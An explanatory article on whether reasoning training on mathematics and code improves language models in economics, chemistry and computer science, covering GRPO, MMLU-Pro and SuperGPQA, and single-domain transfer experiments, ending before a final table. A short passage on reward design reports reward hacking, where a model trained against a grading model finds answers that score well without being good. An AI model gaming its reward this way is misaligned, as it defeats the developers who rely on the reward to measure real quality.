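# Does reasoning training carry over to other disciplines? Economics, chemistry and computer science in language model evaluation

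## Reasoning training and the benchmarks that span disciplines

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which they call pretraining, and then train it further for particular uses. One kind of further training, called reasoning training, aims to make the model work through a problem in written steps before answering. It relies heavily on mathematics problems and programming tasks. Developers then test the models on questions from chemistry, economics, law and many other subjects, some far from anything in the training problems. It is not obvious that practice on equations should help with a question about fiscal policy or, if it does, what has improved.

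Economics, chemistry and computer science are useful subjects for testing whether reasoning training carries over to other disciplines, because the large benchmarks have a separate set of questions for each and the subjects differ in how much calculation they need.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes how it turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into a reasoning model, reports that the base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Most of the information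 such a model has about monopolies or molar masses comes from this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the procedure on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Each item pairs a question with a worked solution written by a person or, often, by a stronger model. The model reads the question and then assigns a probability p to each token in the solution. The loss for each token is −ln p, so a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The procedure changes the parameters to lower the total loss, then moves to the next item.

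The solution comes from outside the model, so it may contain steps and phrasing that the model would almost never produce by itself. The loss trains the model to reproduce all of it, the wording as much as the mathematics. DeepSeek-AI left out SFT when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental first version, because it hypothesized that human solutions would limit what the model tried. The company argues that such solutions often omit the checking and backtracking that a hard problem needs. However, the final DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT twice, and smaller models learned to reason from its solutions.

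### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solution instead of being given one. A program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This training is on-policy, which means that the model learns from its own text (strictly, text from a very recent copy of itself).

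Developers usually turn those rewards into changes in the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict from a partial answer how much reward will follow. This network takes a lot of memory and compute, and its predictions are hard to get right when the model may revise its answer halfway through. GRPO drops the second network and compares several answers to the same question. Because training depends on these comparisons, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

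Take the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?", with 5050 in the answer key. The model writes 16 answers, the number DeepSeek-AI used. Suppose that four of them end in 5050 and twelve do not. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the four correct answers more probable and those of the twelve wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The positive and negative values cancel across the sixteen answers, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both come to about 6.9.

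Two devices keep the model from moving too far at once. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it. The quantity that GRPO maximizes, averaged over the group, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. With ε at 0.2, a correct answer stops contributing once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before. DeepSeek-AI set ε at 10 for the first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1, a very loose limit, because a tight one cut off the learning signal for many tokens. It set β, the weight on drift, at 0.001.

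If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore needs questions that the model could already solve some of the time before this training. Every token in a correct answer also receives the same credit, even the tokens of an error that a later error cancelled out. (A variant of GRPO scores individual steps, but then something has to judge the steps.) A reward of 1 or 0 on an arithmetic problem also carries no information about chemistry or economics. If a model's economics score rises after such training, the model almost certainly already had the facts it uses.

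DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for putting the answer in the right format, weighted equally with the reward for correctness. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the core of the method, with the same advantage formula and 1-or-0 reward.

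### Why mathematics and code dominate

RLVR can only use questions whose answers a program can check easily and reliably. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer qualifies because the program only has to compare two numbers or expressions. So does a programming task, where the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The requirement excludes some mathematics too. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine.

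An essay on the effects of a tariff has no answer key. A developer can train a second model to grade such essays, but the model being trained tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI encountered this problem and used model-graded rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage.

A program can check multiple-choice answers in any subject, but a guess among four to eight options earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, alongside 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems and 15,000 logic problems. Chemistry made up 46.5% of the science questions, so the model practised on roughly ten thousand chemistry questions. Its chemistry results are therefore poor evidence for transfer,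 meaning a change that training causes in performance outside the training domain (the kind of problem used in training). A clean test of transfer needs a model trained on a narrower range of problems.

### MMLU-Pro

A multi-discipline benchmark is a test with questions from many academic subjects. One of the best known is *MMLU-Pro*, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built from an older test, MMLU, on which the leading models all scored around 86% or 87%. The researchers discarded 5,886 questions that more than four out of eight fairly weak models could answer, merged 57 subjects into 14, and added harder problems from a website of worked science problems and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote extra wrong options, and human experts reviewed the results. Of the 12,032 questions, 83% have ten options and the rest have fewer, so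 blind guessing would get a little over 10% right.

The table gives the number of questions in each subject, the share that came from the old MMLU, and the standard error of a subject score when the model gets half the questions right (explained below).

| Subject | Questions | From the old MMLU | Standard error at 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 63% | 1.4 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 32% | 1.4 |
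| Chemistry | 1,132 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Law | 1,101 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Engineering | 969 | 7% | 1.6 |
| Other | 924 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Economics | 844 | 53% | 1.7 |
| Health | 818 | 100% | 1.7 |
| Psychology | 798 | 62% | 1.8 |
| Business | 789 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Biology | 717 | 31% | 1.9 |
| Philosophy | 499 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Computer science | 410 | 67% | 2.5 |
| History | 381 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Whole test | 12,032 | 57% | 0.5 |

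Conference slides by Chen, one of the benchmark's creators, give the same counts. The dataset's public page, *MMLU Pro*, lists small category changes made in October 2025, which may slightly affect scores in individual subjects, mainly health and psychology.

Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering account for 4,751 questions, or 39% of the test. If a model gained ten percentage points in each of these four subjects and nothing elsewhere, its overall score would still rise by about four points. A higher overall score therefore does not show that a model improved in law, history or economics, and readers need the scores for each subject to determine whether it did.

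A subject's name is an imperfect guide to what its questions require. One economics question on the dataset page asks for the long-run mean of a series in which each value equals 0.2 plus 0.4 times the previous value, plus a random disturbance that averages zero. A candidate has to know that such a series settles around a constant mean m, and can then use school algebra to solve m = 0.2 + 0.4m, which gives 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Another economics question asks for the concentration ratio of a monopoly, which is 100 by definition, so there is little to work out.

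Chemistry questions involve even more calculation. In one, the task is to work out how much of a gypsy moth's scent, C₁₈H₃₄O₃, escapes through a pinhole in the time it takes one unit of carbon dioxide to escape. This requires Graham's law, that a gas escapes at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its molar mass. The scent has a molar mass of 298 and carbon dioxide 44, so the answer is 1/√(298/44), or about 0.38 units. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled the law and set up the formula correctly, but miscalculated the scent's molar mass as 218 and chose 0.45, another of the ten options. Better arithmetic would have raised its chemistry score without any more knowledge of chemistry.

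Computer science also has questions of both kinds, though the reasoning is often logical rather than numerical. One question gives a short program with X = 5 and Y = 10 and asks what it displays. The program checks whether X is below 0 (no), then whether X exceeds Y (no), then whether Y is above 0 (yes), so it displays "November". The question contains all the information needed to answer it. Another question asks for the length of the output of SHA-1, a standard function for fingerprinting data. The answer is 160 bits, and reasoning is little help to a candidate who has forgotten it.

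Wang and colleagues compared models that answered at once with the same models working step by step. Working in steps raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro from 53.5% to 72.6%, but added only 1.5 points on the older MMLU. The much smaller Llama-3-8B gained 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro. Expert annotators also examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 12% to calculation and 35% to missing knowledge. The sample is small and covers one model from 2024, but if the breakdown is roughly right, better reasoning or arithmetic could in principle remove about half of the errors, but not the third or so that came from missing knowledge.

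### SuperGPQA and GPQA

SuperGPQA is larger and, for most models, harder. The research collective M-A-P built it with ByteDance's Seed team and 2077.AI. *SuperGPQA* (2025) describes 26,529 graduate-level questions in 285 narrow subfields, with an average of 9.67 answer options per question. Economics has 873 questions, chemistry 1,769 and computer science 763. Economics is one of the 13 top-level disciplines, while chemistry is a field within science and computer science a field within engineering. A study that reports only the top-level scores therefore has no separate score for chemistry or computer science.

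The benchmark's creators also found that 66% of science questions need mathematical calculation or formal reasoning, compared with 55% in engineering, 20.5% in economics and below 1% in law and philosophy. On this measure, economics is much closer to the humanities than to physics, so it is a harder test of transfer from mathematics than its equations might suggest. MMLU-Pro has no comparable count, but nearly half of its economics questions came from the website of worked problems, so its economics section may well be more quantitative. A gain on one benchmark therefore need not appear on the other.

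SuperGPQA reports that, during the test's construction, several leading models reproduced wrong answers from online exercise sites, including the working, which it takes as a sign of leakage. A model can evidently answer a question correctly, or repeat a specific error, because the page was in its training data.

GPQA covers less ground, with 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that skilled and motivated non-experts answer 34% of them correctly. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPQA is relevant to chemistry but has no questions on economics or computer science.

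The best models have little room to improve on GPQA Diamond. CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, a public list of results, showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3% in April 2026, with three more models above 90%. Specialists with doctorates score about 65% in their own field. Stronger models have come out since. DeepSeek-R1 reached 84.0% on MMLU-Pro in early 2025, and its 61.8% on SuperGPQA was the best result when that benchmark appeared. Smaller open models, which researchers outside the big companies can afford to retrain, started much lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 28.8% on SuperGPQA, so it has plenty of room for a measurable gain.

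### How precise a subject score is

A subject score is the share of correct answers on one subject's questions, and those questions are a sample of the many that the examiners might have asked. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to report this uncertainty as a matter of course. For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

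√(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error for economics on MMLU-Pro is √(0.25/844), or about 1.7 percentage points. It is 1.5 points for chemistry, 2.5 for computer science and 0.5 for the whole test. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a computer science score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 45% to 55%.

Comparing a model before and after training involves two such scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score, or 2.4 points for economics and 3.5 for computer science. Chance could then easily produce a three-point rise in computer science, while the same rise on the whole test would be more than four standard errors. Because both versions of the model answer the same questions, a paired test can narrow the margin of error, but searching 14 subjects for one whose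 score changed widens it again.

Scores vary with the sample of questions and, for most models, from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. On GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions and scores near 91%, the standard error is about two points, and the five leading models on the April 2026 list lie within 1.8 points of each other.

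### The two questions

When reasoning training covers a narrow domain, the first question is whether the broad score rises by more than chance would produce, and the second is why any subject far from that domain improves. The first can be answered without the second, as DeepSeek-AI's own figures show. Between two checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1, a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the MMLU-Pro score from 74.1% to 83.8%, which is too large a gain on 12,032 questions for sampling error to explain. But the reasoning data included chemistry, physics, biology and logic questions, and the MMLU-Pro result is a single total for 14 subjects. The gain might reflect better arithmetic in the quantitative subjects, practice with multiple-choice science, fuller use of knowledge from pretraining, or some mixture, and the two totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

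## Experiments that train on one domain and test on the others

DeepSeek-R1's gains are hard to interpret because its training mixed mathematics, code, logic and science. Single-domain experiments avoid this by training separate copies of one starting model, each on a different kind of problem, and giving every copy the same tests. If the copy trained only on mathematics then does better on science questions, the improvement cannot come from practice on science questions.

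### The GURU transfer table

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran this experiment on six domains. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, and drew 3,000 at random from each domain. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with seven billion parameters that has had only pretraining. Using GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0, they trained six copies on one domain each and a seventh on all 18,000 problems. They then repeated the experiment with the 32B model.

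| Domain | Training problems | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mostly competition problems | MATH500, AMC, AIME 2024 |
| Code | Programming tasks | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench |
| Science | Physics, chemistry and biology questions with free answers | A sample of SuperGPQA |
| Logic | Zebra, ordering and graph puzzles, coloured-grid puzzles | Zebra, ordering and coloured-grid puzzles |
| Simulation | Working out a program's output or input without running it | More of the same (CodeI/O) |
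| Tabular | Questions about tables (HiTab, MultiHierTT) | Held-out questions from the same two sets |

The next table gives the gain of each 7B copy over the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over the tests in each domain.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
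| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tabular | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Mathematics training added 17.0 points in mathematics, 5.2 in science and only 1.5 in logic. Code training added 7.2 points in science and 5.9 in mathematics, but only 1.5 in simulation, even though simulation problems are about programs. The MMLU-Pro computer science question that asks what a short program displays is a simulation problem, so practice at writing programs may do little for that part of computer science.

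Science training raised mathematics by 16.5 points, almost as much as mathematics training did, but it raised science by only 3.7, the smallest gain in the science column. The training questions did not closely match the test, SuperGPQA, which is entirely multiple-choice and extends to law and history. Cheng and colleagues had kept only physics, chemistry and biology questions and removed the multiple-choice ones. A small language model also judged the science answers during training, which gives a noisier reward than comparing two numbers.

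Logic training added 25.4 points in logic and nothing in simulation, but it improved code scores more than mathematics training did. Simulation training raised scores in every domain by at least 4.4 points. Tabular training added 23.2 points in its own domain and 11.5 in mathematics. The copy trained on all six domains scored higher than the single-domain copies in mathematics, code and science, and came within two points of them in the other three domains. Its training set had the same number of problems per domain as theirs, so it had six times as many in total.

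### What 200 questions can support

Cheng and colleagues limited these tests to 200 questions per task to save computing time, although their list of test sizes gives more for a few, such as 500 for MATH500. All the scores in the science column come from one sample of 200 SuperGPQA questions. At 30% accuracy, such a score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4.6 points.

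The surprising gap between code training and science training, 7.2 points against 3.7, amounts to seven of the 200 questions. It could still be chance even when the two copies are compared question by question. If they disagreed on 40 questions, the net difference would have a standard error of √40, or about six questions. The 32B results are another reason not to read much into the order, since mathematics training added the most in science (8.9 points) and code training tied with tabular training for the least (3.9).

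The general rise is more convincing than the ranking. All six specialists gained in science at both sizes. These twelve gains are not independent, because specialists of the same size share a starting score and a set of questions. Cheng and colleagues also picked each specialist's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests, which inflates the gains somewhat. Even so, the improvement is probably real.

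None of this evidence separates chemistry, economics and computer science. A random sample of 200 SuperGPQA questions would contain about 13 on chemistry, seven on economics and six on computer science.

### Pretraining exposure as an explanation

Cheng and colleagues attribute the results in their table to how often each domain appears in pretraining data. Mathematics, code and science are common there, so the model already has the relevant knowledge and methods, and almost any reasoning training elicits them. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are rarer, so the model has to learn those skills by training on problems of the same kind.

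They offered this as a hypothesis and did not measure how much data from each domain Qwen2.5 was pretrained on. Cheng and colleagues later published a version at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and its abstract omits the explanation. The explanation does appear in *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university where many of the team work, but Cheng calls it an assumption there.

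The table fits this account only loosely. On average, the five copies trained on other domains gained 10.6 points in mathematics, 6.3 in science, 4.3 in tabular, 4.2 in code, 2.5 in logic and 1.5 in simulation. Code, supposedly a common domain, gained no more from training on other domains than tabular questions did. Training on a domain's own data, however, added 9.3 points for code and 23.2 for tabular. The published heat map scales its colours within each column, so a large gain from a domain's own data makes the other gains in that column look small.

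A large gain from a domain's own data may also reflect similarity between the training and test problems rather than a new skill. In the logic, simulation and tabular domains, both sets of problems came from the same datasets or puzzle generators, so the copy had practised the exact format of the test. The match was mostly looser in mathematics, code and science. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a domain being rare in pretraining from the effect of its training problems resembling the test.

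The distinction is even less clear at 32B, where mathematics training raised the average of the task scores by 11.5 points in code, 12.5 in tabular tasks and 7.5 in logic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gains extend modestly to tabular tasks, and attribute this to the larger model's greater capacity and better instruction following.

Better evidence for the general idea comes from experiments that control the pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though about 1% of the data was enough. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws on this result and on an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, in which a model that had stalled under reinforcement learning kept improving once it was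 given extra pretraining on text rich in certain reasoning behaviours. So exposure during pretraining probably matters. But if 1% is enough, the question is whether the data includes a skill at all, and it is not obvious that table reading is missing, given how many tables there are on the web.

### Later replications

Experiments from 2026 mostly reproduce the pattern, though not the explanation. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised its MATH500 score. Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, improved somewhat with training on domains other than science, but less readily than mathematics scores did. Logic and puzzle scores hardly changed without training on logic or puzzle data.

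*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model grading the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Such a large gain from chat practice can hardly consist of newly learned mathematics. This supports the part of the exposure account that concerns common domains.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found mathematics the best training domain, with positive transfer to every other domain and a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning. But mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on others, and training on database queries lowered its result by 4.0 points. In Cheng's table and in *When Domains Interact*, by contrast, mathematics gained from every training domain. Part of the conflict may arise because the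 figures in the 2026 bounds paper are changes in a statistical bound for compressed models, not in plain accuracy. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that transfer varies sharply with the training domain, so it would be too broad to say that any reasoning training helps.

### Pass@k and harder mathematics

Cheng and colleagues tested their account in a second way, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent try, then

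pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A question with a pass@1 of 2% has a pass@64 of 73%, while a question the model never solves stays at zero for every k. If the starting model catches up with the trained one at large k, training has mainly raised the frequency of solutions the starting model could already produce. If it never catches up, training has probably added new solutions, or at least made very rare ones frequent enough to be usable.

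The researchers ran this test on models they had trained on all 92,000 problems. On AIME 2024, the secondary-school competition, the curves for the 7B model and its starting model cross at k = 64. On zebra puzzles, which involve filling in a grid of people and attributes from a list of clues, both trained models reached solutions beyond the range of their starting models. The 7B model's curve levelled off at around k = 32, while the 32B model's kept rising up to k = 256. These results match the exposure account's prediction that training brings out mathematical ability the models already have but teaches them puzzle-solving as a new skill.

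The account fits less well at 32B, where the trained model stays ahead throughout and the AIME curves never cross, even though mathematics is supposed to be the common domain. Because the training set also included zebra puzzles, the curves are evidence that puzzle practice can teach puzzle-solving, which is half of the account, but they don't show whether mathematics practice could also have taught it. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and Cheng and colleagues found that the curves shift with the sampling settings, so they recommend caution in reading pass@k as the limit of what a model can do.

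The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either their full range of mathematics problems or a harder selection. Using the harder selection instead of the full range raised the mathematics scores, from 52.1% to 58.4% on AMC and from 15.8% to 21.7% on AIME, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

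The starting model scored 72.6% on HumanEval, so harder mathematics did not damage its programming, but it removed nearly all of the benefit that easier mathematics had brought. On 164 questions, the difference between easier and harder mathematics is about two standard errors, so it may be partly luck, but the researchers also saw accuracy collapse after roughly 100 training steps. The simplest form of the exposure account has trouble explaining this result, because HumanEval belongs to a common domain, yet the gain from reasoning training depended on which mathematics problems the model practised. The difficulty of the problems may also explain why mathematics training improved code so little in the transfer table, since those 3,000 problems came from the harder selection.

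### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, an ICLR 2026 paper. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They used GRPO to train three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. The knowledge set covered many subjects but excluded mathematics, code and pure recall. They then gave each copy 16 tests, including five knowledge tests that covered medicine (two of them), law, finance and checking claims against tables.

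Their main measure pools the tests in a domain:

Δ = Σ N R (accuracy after − accuracy before) / Σ N R

where N is the number of questions in a test and R the number of times the model took it. Mathematics training gave +3.13 points in mathematics and −1.81 on everything else, both statistically significant. None of the three copies gained significantly outside its training domain when the other two domains were pooled. The mathematics and code copies both fell on the knowledge tests. The knowledge copy gained significantly in mathematics but fell on the knowledge tests too, even though its average reward during training had risen by 71%.

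Hu and colleagues attribute this to how structured the reasoning is. Structured reasoning, as in mathematics and code, follows deterministic logical steps and needs precise syntax. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of operations or formal notation, and it requires background knowledge, interpretation and tolerance of ambiguity. They argue that skills transfer between structured domains, and to some extent from unstructured to structured ones, but not from structured to unstructured. Their survey of 18 released models shows the same pattern on average.

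To support the split, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test questions and GPT-4o label each step of the solutions by type, such as planning, setting up, executing or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence, Σ (p − q) ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of a given type of step in the two domains. The divergence is zero for identical mixes. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. By this measure mathematics is much closer to the knowledge tests than code is, so the domains look more like points on a scale than two separate groups.

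The distinction between structured and unstructured questions applies within academic subjects as well as between them. In economics, a question that asks for the long-run mean of a series is structured once the candidate knows the relevant fact, while a question about how a court would treat a merger is not. If Hu and colleagues are right, mathematics training should help with the quantitative part of economics and most of chemistry, and do little for the rest.

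The pooled change after mathematics training is negative (−1.8 points) because the formula gives more weight to tests with more questions. That is a reasonable choice, but the plain average of the changes on the twelve tests outside mathematics is +0.5 points. Scores rose on eight of those tests and fell on four, two of them by 0.3 points or less. By far the largest drop was on FinBench, the finance test, from 52.0% to 44.7%, and with the weighting it almost certainly accounts for most of the negative total.

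Each result also comes from a single training run, and the significance test covers only the sampling of questions. When Hu and colleagues ran a longer training on mathematics, the score outside mathematics had fallen by 0.92 points after 600 steps, about half the fall in the main run after 625 steps. The two runs therefore differed by almost a point after nearly the same amount of training, which is a large part of the measured effect.

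### The Llama run

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside it, both statistically significant. Their summary plays down this positive transfer. They judge generalization by the gap between the two gains, which is 5.06 points for Llama and 4.94 for the Qwen-based model, and conclude that neither model generalizes. By that measure, a model that gains six points in mathematics and one point outside it does no better than a model that gains three in mathematics and loses two outside it. For anyone asking whether reasoning training helps in other subjects, whether scores in those subjects rise or fall matters more than the gap.

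Llama's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5% after training on mathematics alone. The model cannot have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems. The knowledge was presumably already in the model, which had either failed to reach the right answers or given them in a form that the grading program could not read. The result is consistent with the idea that training brings out what the model learned in pretraining, but also with the possibility that training mainly taught it to finish with a clear answer.

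### Base and instruction-tuned starting models

The same uncertainty affects much of the work that starts from base models. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addressed it by giving two versions of one model the same GRPO training on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had only been pretrained, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions, partly through SFT.

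Code training lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruct model's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, while the instruct model lost only three points. Li and colleagues found that after code training, the base model often formatted its answers to other tasks inconsistently, so the grading program could not extract them. At least some of this negative transfer therefore reflects formatting problems rather than lost ability.

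Positive transfer can be misleading in the same way. On ZebraLogicBench, a public set of zebra puzzles, the base model scored 0.3%. Training on mathematics raised its score to 21.5%, and training on code raised it to 31.2%. The instruct model scored 31.5% before any of this training, and training it on either domain changed its score by at most two points. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore also produces most of the improvement seen in the base model.

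Li and colleagues also varied the template, the standard wording that surrounds each question. They trained the instruct model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model scored 69.0% on MATH500 before this training. Afterwards, it scored 73.2% with the template used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's usual template. That gap is too large to plausibly reflect a change in mathematical skill, and an experimenter who tested with only one template would report either a small gain or a near-total collapse.

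### Reconciling the results

The three studies share four tests, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the change in points on three of these tests after mathematics training. It omits the fourth, AIME 2024, which has too few questions to be useful here. For Li and colleagues, the figures are from training on the DeepScaleR problems.

| Study and starting model | MATH500 before | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
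|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.0% | +17.6 | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 46.9% | +32.9 | +16.3 | +14.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 56.4% | +19.6 | +11.9 | −25.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | +3.6 | −4.9 | −9.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.2% | +2.9 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.4% | +7.4 | +3.6 | −16.6 |

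Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting model. The base models gained 18 to 33 points on MATH500, while the instruction-tuned and distilled models gained three to seven. Any reasoning training can teach a base model a lot, including how to work through a question and where to put the answer, and these habits help on nearly every test. The 1.5B model in *Breaking Barriers* already had these habits before the experiment, so its result is closer to a measure of what mathematics practice adds beyond them, which was very little.

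The effect of size is harder to judge, because only Cheng and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest fixed. Their 32B model gained more than their 7B model in most places, perhaps because it had more knowledge to bring out. But before training, the 32B model scored ten points lower on MATH500 than the 7B model. A larger model from the same family should not be worse at mathematics, so its starting score probably understates its ability, which would make every gain in its row too large. Cheng and colleagues tried to control for this by training until accuracy levelled off and using one prompt throughout. Those steps make the trained copies comparable with each other but do not correct a starting score that is too low.

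The choice of test can reverse the conclusion even within a domain. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python programs, yet in two of the six rows the same training raised the score on one and lowered it on the other. One model gained 12 points on HumanEval after mathematics training, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that such training tends to harm programming. They gave the model three worked examples before each MBPP question and none on HumanEval, so the difference in prompts is a more likely explanation for the conflicting results. Scores on zebra puzzles also depend on the test used. Mathematics training added nothing to the 7B base model's score in GURU, for which Cheng and colleagues generated their own large puzzles, but it added 21 points when Li and colleagues tested the same base model on a public set that is easier to score well on.

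*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that the conflicting findings on transfer are compatible. It trains Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The models differ in family and in earlier training, so any difference in their results could come from either factor. Separating the two would take base and instruction-tuned versions of several model families, with repeated training runs and the same prompts.

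FinBench is the closest test of economics in these experiments, and its results are inconsistent. Mathematics training lowered the distilled Qwen model's score by 7.3 points and raised Llama's by 1.5.

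## Experiments that keep the questions fixed and change the training method

The single-domain experiments all used reinforcement learning, and much of the difference in their results came from the starting model. Many developers instead train on a stronger model's solutions, which takes less compute. The training method may matter as much for transfer as the choice of problems, but comparing two released models cannot show this because they usually differ in their training problems too. A controlled comparison trains two copies of the same starting model on the same questions and changes only the training method.

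### The same mathematics by SFT and by reinforcement learning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and rewarding correct final answers. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B solve the same problems and kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and another on solutions written with that mode off.

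Both methods went through the questions about one and a half times, but the reinforcement learning model wrote about 1.1 million answers of its own during training. SFT's learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, was 50 times as high as reinforcement learning's. The two methods normally need different rates, but a high rate can itself damage abilities that the training does not exercise.

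The table gives the scores in per cent.

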